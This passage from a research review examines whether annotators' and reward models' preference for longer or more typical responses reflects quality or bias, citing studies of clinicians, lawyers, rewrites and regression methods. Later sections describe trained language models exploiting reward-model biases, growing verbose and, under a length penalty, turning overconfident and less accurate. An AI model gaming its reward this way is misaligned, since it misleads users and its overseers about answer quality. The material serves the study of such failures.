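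Length explained less of the ratings that participants gave after a full conversation. Adjusting for length reduced the lead over the off-the-shelf model from 4.3 to 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale for the model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, and from 5.8 to 3.3 points for the individually adapted model. Participants may have relied less on length once they knew the models better. However, these adjustments use the length of the whole conversation, which could itself depend on how much participants liked the model. Adjusting for the length of the first response avoids this problem.

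The participants' preference for longer answers overlaps with a preference for specific ones. An AI grader scored how concrete and tailored each response was on a ten-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite, but only 1.28 times after controlling for length. Specific answers therefore tend to be longer, so if length is a regression's only measure of content, its coefficient includes part of the preference for specificity.

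### Clinicians' votes

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found in *Preferred, Not Safer* that experts also tend to choose longer answers. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers to medical questions, without knowing which model wrote each one. The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones.

The clinicians had also rated the answers on several criteria. The researchers used 5,168 comparisons to test how well different groups of features predicted the votes. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if a regression predicts no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 as its predictions become perfect. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, reached 0.588. Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, and all the features together reached 0.731.

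Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. But the two groups contain much of the same information. Adding the surface features to accuracy and harmlessness raised the figure by only 0.18, far less than it should have if the groups were unrelated. Completeness is also odd to call superficial in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient. The result supports a role for presentation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

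The failure rates are harder to reconcile with the idea that longer answers win because they are better. When the researchers divided the answers into short and long, clinicians failed 50% of the long answers and 24% of the short ones on accuracy, and 50% and 23% on harmlessness. However, this comparison pools answers to different questions, and models may write more when a case is difficult. In a vote, both answers concern the same case, and the longer one could still usually be better.

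### Matching the lengths

Hu and colleagues also tried to remove the length difference between the compared answers. They asked 25 researchers and technology professionals to compare answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The raters first compared each answer under test with GPT-4's ordinary answer, which averaged 364 words, and then with a new GPT-4 answer whose length fell in the same 200-word range as the answer under test.

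When the researchers told GPT-4 to be detailed, its answers won 62% of comparisons with the ordinary opponents but 56% with opponents whose answers were of similar length. The win rate of detailed answers from Llama 3 70B fell from 46% to 42%, and that of detailed answers from Qwen1.5 72B fell from 46% to 40%. Drops like these would be expected if annotators favoured longer text.

The results for concise answers are less consistent. GPT-4's win rate rose from 11% against ordinary opponents to 30% against short ones, but Llama's rose only from 6% to 7% and Qwen's stayed at about 9%. If people had rejected the concise answers mainly for being short, all three models should have done better against short opponents. The short opponents also differed from the ordinary ones in content, so even GPT-4's improvement isn't purely an effect of length.

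### How a modest skew grows in training

A preference for longer text can be mild among annotators and much stronger in the models trained on their choices. Suppose a reward model learned only that the longer reply in HH wins 58% of the time. It would score the longer reply higher by log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. If it then ranked pairs of replies by score, it would put the longer one first every time, even though annotators chose the shorter one in 42% of pairs.

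Real reward models also use the content, so the effect is smaller. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs where annotators chose the longer reply and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Readers can combine these accuracies with the 58% share to calculate how often each reward model scores the longer reply higher.

| Reward model | Right when the longer reply won | Right when the shorter reply won | Prefers the longer reply |
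|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 81% | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen, corrected for length | 74% | 66% | 57% |
| Gemma, ordinary | 81% | 48% | 69% |
| Gemma, corrected for length | 69% | 66% | 54% |

Annotators chose the longer reply in 58% of pairs, but the ordinary reward models scored it higher in 65% and 69%. When annotators had chosen the shorter reply, the ordinary Gemma model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. The corrected models were trained by first learning how the reward varies with length, then making the reward model's scores less correlated with that pattern.

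Training the language model can enlarge the skew further. The formula for the fully trained model divides the difference of 0.32 by β = 0.1 to give 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the longer reply by e^3.2, or about 25. A model that originally wrote two equally good replies equally often would then write the longer one 96% of the time. The 96% figure is for the theoretical optimum, and training may stop well before reaching it.

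Zhao and colleagues measured the practical effect using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without using reward scores directly. They took 8,000 existing pairs and replaced the human choices with those of either an ordinary reward model or a corrected one, keeping the replies the same. The ordinary labels made the trained models' responses more than 40% longer: Qwen averaged 254 tokens, compared with 174 using the corrected labels, and Gemma averaged 267, compared with 189. GPT-4, acting as a judge, nevertheless preferred the models trained on the corrected labels more often.

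Limiting length during data collection doesn't necessarily stop models trained on the ratings from writing longer responses. In the original PRISM study, researchers told the models to keep responses under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. The models that the *PRISM-X* team fine-tuned on those ratings still wrote first responses 16% longer than the off-the-shelf model's. They also scored higher for flattery and specificity, so some of the extra text may have come from learning to flatter users or to give more concrete advice.

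Averaging several reward models is another possible remedy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because the models share some of their errors. Averaging helps when one model overrates a response that the others score correctly, but it can't help much with length if every model learned from data in which the longer response usually won.

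The growth probably has a limit. In the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant λ would therefore underestimate the advantage of extra length among short replies and overestimate it among long ones. But this curve, like the plot by Shen and colleagues, pools different prompts and shows a reward model's scores, not annotators' judgements.

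Much of the length bias in the ordinary reward models goes beyond what the annotators' choices support. If annotators had preferred longer text as strongly as these models did, the corrected models, which have less length bias, should have been worse at predicting their choices. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and rose from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma. Reward-model scores are therefore a poor guide to how strongly people prefer longer text.

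## The case that the coefficients measure quality

A longer answer has room for more of what the reader asked for, and competent writing tends to use words to which a base model assigns high probability. An annotator who cared only about quality would therefore often choose the longer or more typical response. A regression on those choices would give positive coefficients for length and typicality even though the annotator had no bias.

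To see this in the equation, suppose that quality rises with length, apart from a remainder that is unrelated to length:

quality difference = b × (length difference) + remainder

Substituting this into the equation for preferences gives

logit P(A beats B) = (λ + b) × (length difference) + remainder

When a regression leaves out quality, it estimates roughly λ + b, although omitting the remainder also shrinks the coefficient somewhat. If b is large enough, the estimate can be positive even when annotators are indifferent to extra words (λ = 0) or dislike them (λ < 0). The same applies to α. On the quality view, b makes up most of the published coefficients.

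### Information and length

Hu and colleagues propose an explanation for b for length. They call length a surface factor and split judged quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that an annotator accepts a response. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

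If the length coefficient measures quality, longer answers win because they contain more information, and padding shouldn't help. Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers made of three copies of the same text won fewer than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly, although their entropy was similar to that of ordinary answers. Detailed answers had higher entropy and won more often.

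Win rates also eventually stopped rising with length. Against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons and answers averaging 708 words won 71%. Answers averaging 913 words won only 67%, even though their entropy was higher still.

These results describe an AI judge, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators. They also don't test whether the two parts of quality add together. Entropy and length rise together in the detailed answers, so either could explain why those answers won. The pasted answers separate the two, but they contain the same text three times, which any reader would notice.

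More direct evidence comes from the same study, in which the 25 people also judged answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be relevant, logical and detailed. These answers won 66.7% of comparisons with ordinary answers and 58.9% of comparisons with answers of similar length. About half of their lead over 50% remained when the lengths were similar, and length can explain little of that half. The other half could come from a preference for length or from the additional information in longer answers.

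### What matching on correctness leaves out

The HelpSteer estimate of α comes from pairs with equal correctness scores, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and relevance. HelpSteer also has scores for coherence and complexity, but the regression uses neither.

Scores are whole numbers, so two answers that deserve 2.6 and 3.4 would both receive a 3. If the true quality of answers scored 3 is spread evenly from 2.5 to 3.5, two picked at random will differ by a third of a point on average. In the matched pairs, a response that is more typical by one standard deviation wins about 59% of the time. A small difference in quality would be enough to produce that win rate, and a five-point scale could easily miss it.

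The same person may have scored both helpfulness and correctness. Someone who likes a response overall may score it higher on every attribute, which researchers who study essay marking call a halo effect. The correctness score would then partly reflect that overall impression, when it should be independent of it.

A halo doesn't necessarily inflate α, however. Suppose annotators like typical text and raise both of its scores. A less typical response would then have to be more correct to receive the same correctness score. The more typical response in a matched pair would therefore be the less correct one, and the estimate of α would be too low. A halo makes the estimate harder to interpret, but it isn't in itself an argument for the quality view.

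### Lawyers comparing legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts can recognise differences in quality that the researchers had built into the answers. It used 30 legal tasks of the kind that large US law firms handle, such as outlining a reply brief or summarising a credit agreement. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Its instructions set six dimensions of quality, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to the same level.

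The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between tasks where they chose the better answer in each pair, with no ties allowed, and tasks where they scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts.

| | Side-by-side comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| How often the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
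| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two win rates differ by 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6. The rank correlation is 1 when the judgements put the three levels in the intended order and 0 when the judgements are unrelated to that order. The rank correlation is much more impressive than the win rate because it pools many lawyers' judgements on each task, and a group can recover an order reliably even if each member is often wrong.

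The rubric scores also suggest how much of the difference in quality matching can miss. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate answers on a single criterion, the scores were equal 75% of the time, and the excellent answer scored higher 14% of the time and lower 10.5% of the time. An analyst who matched answers on one such criterion would keep most of the pairs and treat them as equally good, even though the model had written them to different standards. But rubric criteria often check for specific points, so a general correctness score might distinguish the answers better.

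The results so far support the view that experts reward quality, but no regression on these comparisons can separate the effect of quality from that of length. The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the side-by-side comparisons, and the typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate answer to the same task. The lawyers chose the better answer about two-thirds of the time, and they chose the longer answer about as often.

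The win rate also varied little with the size of the length difference. The better answer won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). If lawyers rewarded every additional word, the win rate should have risen clearly with the gap. They could still have simply preferred the longer answer, regardless of how much longer it was, and Yang and colleagues consider the data compatible with this.

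### Reversing the length order

Yang and colleagues then asked some of the lawyers to judge pairs again with the length order reversed. The researchers kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, using the same settings plus a target length. The target reversed the original gap, so if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target was 1,300. They accepted the new answer only if it was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer.

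Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgements. The comparison is with their own earlier judgements of the original pairs.

| Excellent answer against | Judgements | Won before | Won after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

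To divide the original lead between length and everything else, the researchers used a simple model in which Q is the contribution of quality and L that of length:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5) and 7.0 for Q (0.7 to 13.2). Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original lead of 20.3 points, and the excellent answer would win 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. The intervals are wide because they come from resampling only twelve lawyers, and they don't account for correlation between judgements of the same task.

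The model assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a language model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 will probably cover more of the legal issues. Yang and colleagues accept this, and say that the calculation doesn't separate length bias from real differences in quality.

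The same two win rates lead to different conclusions if the longer version improved. The table below still assumes that length helps and hurts equally, but varies the quality of the new answers.

| Quality of the lengthened answers | Lead due to length | Lead due to quality | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far behind the excellent answers as before | 13.3 points | 7.0 points | 66% |
| Equal to the excellent answers | 6.3 points | 14.0 points | 31% |
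| Better, by enough to win 56% of the time on quality | 0 points | 20.3 points | 0% |

Quality alone can explain the coefficients only if the last row is true, which would mean the model produced better work when told to write longer answers of intermediate or good quality than when told to write excellent ones. This is possible, since the excellent answers had no length target, but the middle row seems a more plausible limit. If the middle row is the limit, length itself influenced these lawyers, though perhaps only half as much as the simple model suggests.

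### Rewriting one feature at a time

Another approach is to change a single feature of an answer and keep its content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. Their counterfactual pairs took three steps:

1. GPT-4o answered a question.
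2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature. For length, the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the result to weaken the feature again.

The comparison is between the texts from steps 2 and 3. The model has rewritten both, so any general change from rewriting, such as a smoother style, should affect both and largely cancel out. Comparing the step 2 text with the original answer would mix those changes with the effect of length.

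For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority vote. People could choose a tie. Crowd workers judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

| Feature strengthened | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

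The length result is among the best evidence for the quality view. When the extra words were meant to add nothing, people preferred the shorter version about two times in three. That is a log-odds of about −0.68, so λ would be negative for this kind of lengthening. A positive coefficient in ordinary preference data could then come from b alone.

The percentage is imprecise. It matches 30 wins in the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%. Agreement was also lower for length than for any other feature. The published agreement rate implies that all three people made the same choice in only about 14 of the 89 pairs. Many of the differences were probably too small for people to have strong opinions about.

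The researchers also looked for the five features in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train the reward models in the study. When only one response contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list-like structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The researchers treat these labels as human preferences, but Skywork pools several datasets, and some of its labels may not come from people.

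Jargon fits the quality view well. In ordinary data, answers with more jargon are slightly more likely to be preferred, perhaps because knowledgeable answers use technical terms. But when a rewrite adds jargon to the same content, people heavily reject it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that such changes occur because a feature is easier to notice when nothing else varies.

The pattern varies by feature. For length, the correlation with human labels was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so this sample doesn't show a preference for longer answers that reverses after rewriting. The preference for structure was stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, and people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. Across all five features, the average correlation with people's choices in the rewritten pairs was −0.12,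 compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. These averages combine features that people liked with features they disliked, so they don't show how people responded to length.

### What each method has to assume

Matching, covariate adjustment and rewriting are all meant to remove b from the estimate. Covariate adjustment adds measures of quality to the regression, as the arena studies do with each model's strength.

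| Method | Assumption needed to read the coefficient as a bias | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a score | Responses with equal scores are equally good in every respect linked to length or typicality | The score is coarse or covers only one aspect of quality |
| Covariate adjustment | The regression includes every confounder, measured accurately and in the right form | The measures are noisy, or the real relationship is curved |
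| Counterfactual rewriting | The rewrite changes only the feature under study | The rewrite also changes clarity, content or tone |

Noise in a covariate makes adjusting for it less effective. If half of the variation in a correctness score is random error, and true correctness is only weakly related to typicality, adjusting for the score removes only about half of the distortion that correctness causes. Adjustment can also be incomplete if the regression has the wrong form. Zhao and colleagues point out that several corrections for length in reward models assume a straight line, although the relationship they found flattens as responses get longer. If quality also rises with length and then levels off, a straight-line adjustment will not fully account for it.

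Rewriting lets the researcher set the feature, as Zajonc did when he varied how often people saw a word, but the rewriter may also change the quality of the writing. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, the shorter text was condensed from a longer draft, which may have made it tighter, and the longer text may be clumsy. In an example from the paper, the rewrite turns a plain sentence about exercise into a convoluted one that mentions cortisol and 30 minutes of daily jogging. Readers could reject the rewrite for its style, and it also adds facts.

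The methods also estimate different things. Rewriting answers to change their length mostly measures the effect of padding. Matching and adjustment rely on natural differences in length, and naturally longer answers usually have more content. Annotators could dislike padding but reward elaboration, so the negative result for padding is compatible with the positive length coefficients in arena data.

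### The reply from those who see a bias

People who believe in a length bias can accept that longer answers are often better and still doubt that quality explains the whole coefficient. Their best evidence is the reversal experiment, in which lawyers switched to the weaker answer after the model lengthened it.

The rubric scores provide a second argument against the quality view. When lawyers checked answers against specific criteria, the longer, supposedly better answers scored higher only 54.2% of the time. If those answers contained much more useful analysis, they should have scored higher more often, especially since the criteria the researchers examined were mainly about completeness. The lawyers may instead have relied on length when they compared answers quickly, which Yang and colleagues mention as one possible reason why comparisons took less time. They also suggest that experienced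 lawyers recognise qualities such as strategic judgement that are hard to put in a rubric, which would fit the quality view.

The results by lawyers' experience don't clearly support the explanation that length signals quality. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the higher-quality answer about 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more did so only 56% of the time. If length had been a reliable sign of good legal work, the most experienced lawyers should have been at least as likely to choose the longer answer as less experienced ones. But the most experienced group had only seven lawyers, and they may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the instructions.

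The crowd workers who rejected padding may also have read more carefully than ordinary annotators. They had to justify each choice in writing, and each could judge at most three pairs per study. Annotators who work through hundreds of pairs have more reason to use length as a shortcut.

Typical answers are sometimes clearer, but quality explains the whole typicality coefficient only if, among equally correct answers, the more typical ones are better often enough to produce it. Nobody has yet measured whether they are. In the jargon study, people chose the version in everyday words about 79% of the time, which could also support a typicality bias. But the rewriting instruction was to produce text suited to a technical audience, so lay readers had a good reason to find the jargon version less useful. The study also didn't measure how probable either version was under a base model.

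The reward models' preference for the lengthened answers doesn't strengthen this reply, because a model trained on answers whose length usually reflects their content can learn to reward length itself.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

For length, the experiment has to vary content and wording separately. Writers could prepare three answers to each prompt:

- a concise answer that makes three useful points;
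- a padded answer that makes the same three points in twice as many words;
- a fuller answer that makes six useful points and is as long as the padded one.

Before the main experiment, a separate group of experts would list the points in each answer and check that the padded version added none and was no harder to follow. Ordinary annotators would then compare the answers under their usual instructions and at their usual speed, with a tie option. If they preferred the padded answer to the concise one, this would be a length bias. If they preferred the concise answer to the padded one and the fuller answer to both, the positive coefficients in natural data would probably reflect content. Length and content could also both affect their ratings, and the experiment would show how large each effect is.

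Typicality is harder to isolate, because changing a text's probability means changing its words. Researchers could write several paraphrases of each answer and select pairs of equal length with different per-token log-likelihoods. One group would rate the paraphrases for clarity and accuracy, and then a second group would choose between them. If the second group still preferred the more typical paraphrase when the ratings were equal, that would weaken the case that the coefficients measure quality. But the ratings would have the same limits as the correctness scores in HelpSteer, and a familiar phrase may be easier to understand, which some people would count as part of quality.

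A stricter test would keep the text fixed and vary annotators' familiarity with it. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to read different phrasings in an unrelated task, then ask everyone to compare the same pairs of responses. Because the pairs would be identical for both groups, a difference in their choices could come only from the earlier exposure. This would show that familiarity affects preference ratings when quality is held exactly fixed, which no existing study of preference data shows. To learn how much of α familiarity explains, researchers would still need to know how closely base-model probability tracks what annotators have read.

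## Whether typicality and length can be told apart

The HelpSteer regression leaves out length, and the arena regressions leave out typicality. These omissions can bias the estimates because both common measures of typicality depend on how many tokens a response has.

### Why the measures move together

The summed log-likelihood falls as a response grows. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this trend but often gives longer responses higher scores. A base model has the least context at the start of a response, so the opening tokens tend to be improbable, and they lower the average less in a longer response. Suppose the first token has a log-probability of −5 and every later token −0.5. A 10-token response then averages −0.95 and a 100-token response −0.55, although the two are equally predictable after the first token.

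Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found a version of this problem in reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that some models write before giving an answer. Their study used no preference data. Developers often choose training traces with the highest per-token log-likelihood, on the theory that these suit the model they are about to train. The researchers tested this method by having four models each write five solutions to each of 800 maths problems, then keeping the five highest-scoring of the 20 solutions to each problem. The method favoured solutions with longer steps, where a step is roughly a sentence.

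They attribute this to the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the solution can change direction there. One example is the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." Its first token has a log-probability of −6.69, and the step averages −2.15. A 67-token step that also begins "But again" has a first token at −5.48 but averages −0.41, because the first token is averaged with 66 others.

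Dilution explains only part of that gap. Without their first tokens, the two steps would average about −1.51 and −0.33, so two-thirds of the difference remains. Text also becomes easier to predict as context builds up. Wang and colleagues found that tokens near the end of a solution had higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning.

They conclude that step length matters more than total length. Within each model's output, longer solutions had higher averages, but the selected solutions were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the rejected ones. One model wrote longer steps than the others and had higher averages at every solution length, which made its solutions more likely to be selected.

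They also report a regression in which total length has almost no effect on the average, but this is weaker evidence. The regression already includes the average for first tokens, the average for all other tokens, and the share of tokens that come first in a step. Together these determine the overall average exactly, so adding total length can't explain any more of it.

Preference datasets contain much shorter texts, and the pattern may differ there. The reversal in the reasoning traces is still a reason not to assume that longer responses have higher per-token averages in any given dataset. Adjusting for total length may not be enough either, because a response of ten short sentences has more improbable sentence openings than an equally long response of three long sentences.

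### What leaving length out does

Leaving out length can distort α in the same way that leaving out quality can distort λ. Take pairs whose responses are equally good, and write T for the typicality difference and L for the length difference. If annotators respond to both, then

logit P(A beats B) = αT + λL

Suppose that the length difference tends to change with the typicality difference:

L = δT + remainder

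The slope δ is the average change in L for each unit of T, and the remainder is unrelated to T. Substituting this into the first equation shows that a regression with only T estimates

apparent α ≈ α + λδ

In an invented dataset, annotators don't care about typicality (α = 0), but every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they prefer a response (λ = 0.5). Responses that are one unit more typical are on average 80 words longer (δ = 0.8). An analyst who doesn't account for length would estimate α at about 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With that estimate, a response that is one unit more typical than its competitor has a 60% chance of being preferred, and the analyst could easily mistake a preference for longer responses for a typicality bias.

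Omitting the remainder also shrinks the estimate slightly. If the remainder is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words, the estimate in this example is about 0.38.

Length differences can also make α appear too low. If more typical responses were 80 words shorter, a true α of zero would appear to be about −0.4, and a true α of 0.4 would appear to be about zero.

The sign and size of the distortion in HelpSteer are unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't report δ or λ for their pairs. To determine them, someone would have to measure δ and λ.

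The odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation of typicality, found with Llama, sets a minimum for the length effect needed to explain it. When typicality (T) and length (L) are both in standard deviations, δ is the correlation between them, which can't exceed 1. If typicality has no effect of its own (α = 0), the length effect λ must therefore be at least log(1.42) = 0.35, and larger if the correlation is below 1.

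| Correlation between typicality and length differences | Minimum odds ratio per standard deviation of length |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.02 |
| 0.3 | 3.22 |

LMSYS estimates the effect of length on arena votes as an odds ratio of 1.28, or 0.25 on the log-odds scale. An effect of that size could explain at most 0.25 of the 0.35 found in HelpSteer, and only about 0.12 if the correlation between length and typicality were 0.5. If HelpSteer's annotators responded to length as arena voters do, length alone would be too weak to produce the HelpSteer result. But they may respond more strongly, so this comparison doesn't replace measuring the length effect in HelpSteer.

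The formula also applies with the features swapped. If annotators favour typical text and longer responses have higher per-token averages, a regression without typicality will overestimate λ. The arena estimates of λ could therefore include some typicality bias.

### Estimating both coefficients together

The most direct remedy is a joint regression, which includes T and L and estimates α and λ at the same time. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, provide a worked example with AI judges, not annotators. Language models compared pairs of short stories, and the researchers modelled the probability of picking story x over story y as

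a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Surprise is the per-token log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so a negative b means that a judge prefers the more predictable story when the lengths are equal. When the base version of OLMo-2 was asked which story was better, its b was −0.057, meaning that one extra unit of surprise lowered a story's chance of being picked by about 6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 12). The intervals for the other six judges included zero. The study used only ten writing prompts, so most of its estimates are imprecise.

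A joint regression can also separate a response's length from its content. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which models both human and AI judgements, includes response length and unique content as separate predictors. Unique content is how much of one response the other doesn't cover, measured with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of texts. Including such a measure brings λ closer to the effect of extra words that add nothing new.

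Joint estimates are less precise when typicality and length are closely correlated. With a correlation of r, the standard error of α grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.15 for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of 0.073 in the HelpSteer regression would become about 0.17. An α of 0.57 would still be clearly positive, but an α of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. More pairs help only if enough of them have a long but atypical response, or a short but typical one. The legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues had the same problem with length and quality.

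If the preference for length levels off, a linear length term may leave some of the length effect in α. Using the log ratio of the lengths or adding a squared term reduces this risk.

### Comparing responses of equal length

Another approach is to keep only pairs of responses with nearly the same length, for example within 10% of each other. The analyst then doesn't need to know how preference changes with length. The choice between summed and per-token log-likelihood also matters much less, because the two measures rank responses of equal length in the same order.

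Comparing only responses of similar length leaves a smaller and possibly unusual sample. If a tenth of the 6,874 HelpSteer pairs remained, the standard error would roughly triple. Prompts that produce answers of similar length may also be simpler or more constrained than the rest. Responses of equal length can still differ in sentence length, so the first tokens of sentences could affect their averages.

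*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, keeps all the pairs and estimates the result at equal length. It regresses the outcome of each comparison on the difference in token counts and uses the intercept as the estimate. In a test of moral judgement, every model favoured the longer candidate, but estimated accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the uncorrected figure.

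To apply this to typicality, an analyst could list the more typical response first in every pair. The intercept would then give the log-odds that the more typical response wins when the lengths are equal. This method requires the length difference to vary enough between pairs. In one of the study's tests, the sentences differ only in a pronoun, which changes the length by a constant amount, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the pronoun.

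### Correcting the typicality measure

Analysts can also try to remove the effect of length from log-likelihood before using it to predict preferences. Wang and colleagues do this for reasoning traces by estimating how average log-likelihood depends on the share of first tokens and subtracting that effect. For preference pairs, the analyst could regress T on L and use the residual as the typicality measure.

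In an ordinary linear regression, this gives exactly the same α as including both features (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem), but in a logistic regression the two are only approximately equal. The correction therefore doesn't avoid the loss of precision in a joint regression, and it gives no estimate of λ. The trend also has to be estimated from differences between responses to the same prompt, because pooling prompts can create a trend that doesn't exist within them.

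Another correction compares the same token positions, such as the first 50 tokens of each response. Both averages then cover the same number of tokens, so the opening has equal weight in each. However, annotators judged the whole response, and the first 50 tokens of a long answer may be introduction, while a short answer has already reached the point. The measure also can't handle responses shorter than the cut-off. Its focus on the opening might be an advantage if early text influences annotators more. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper describing the French voting data, lists the disproportionate influence of the early part of a response among the known biases in preference data.

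Wang and colleagues also tried dropping the first token of every step and averaging the rest. This keeps most of the text, but the "But again" example suggests it removes only part of the relationship with length.

The last option is to subtract the log-probability that the base model gives the response without its prompt:

log p(response | prompt) − log p(response)

This difference, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. It partly offsets the penalty for rare words and unusual names, which are improbable with or without the prompt. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* proposes a text generation method that uses pointwise mutual information to suppress words that are common everywhere and favour words that the context makes more likely.

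Subtracting a response's unprompted probability can remove the typicality that the study is trying to measure. A stock phrase such as "it is important to note" is probable after almost any prompt, so the subtraction removes much of what makes it typical. The resulting score is closer to a measure of relevance than of familiarity, and annotators have good reason to reward relevance.

Unprompted scores also depend on length. Without the prompt, a base model starts with no information about a text's topic, so the opening tokens are especially hard to predict, and they raise the average more in short texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 units of surprise per token when they left out the prompt. They then put the writing prompt in front of every story and averaged only over the story's own tokens. Subtracting the unprompted score would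 bring back the length trend they had tried to remove.

### Formatting and common words

Formatting can affect length, typicality and preference at once. Headings, bullets and bold markers add tokens. Once a list has begun, each new bullet is easy to predict, but the first word after it may be hard to predict, so formatting could raise or lower the per-token average.

*compar:IA* names length, tone and formatting as cues that voters may use when they don't read both responses carefully, and describes the effect of style as hard to separate from genuine preference. A regression on typicality and length therefore also needs counts of headings, list items and bold text, as in the style control used for arena rankings. Speed may also matter on voting sites, since the paper notes that slow responses can lose favour whatever their content. Longer responses usually take longer to finish, so if voters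 penalise the wait, λ will understate how much they like the extra text.

Base models give high probabilities to common words, so an answer in plain language tends to be more typical, and many readers also find it easier to understand. To separate these effects, an analyst could add the average frequency of a response's words in general text as another predictor. α would then describe the preference for predictable combinations of words, beyond any preference for common words.

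Whether the regression should adjust for vocabulary depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that annotators favour stock phrases, vocabulary is a confounder and should be adjusted for. If the claim is that they favour familiar text in general, common words are part of that familiarity, and adjusting for them would remove some of the bias the analyst wants to measure.

### Correcting only one feature

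A developer who finds a length bias may penalise only length in the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can make another bias worse. They studied reward models and the language models trained with them, not annotators.

In the main experiment, a small Llama model was trained to raise its score from a published reward model, minus a penalty for length. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

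| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Neither its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor its tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

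The researchers' explanation is that reward models favour confident text, and a length penalty discourages hedging. Once the model can no longer gain as much reward from longer answers, it gains more from sounding sure. They call this reward bias substitution. Accuracy could also have fallen simply because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question, so the rise in confidence is the more direct sign of substitution.

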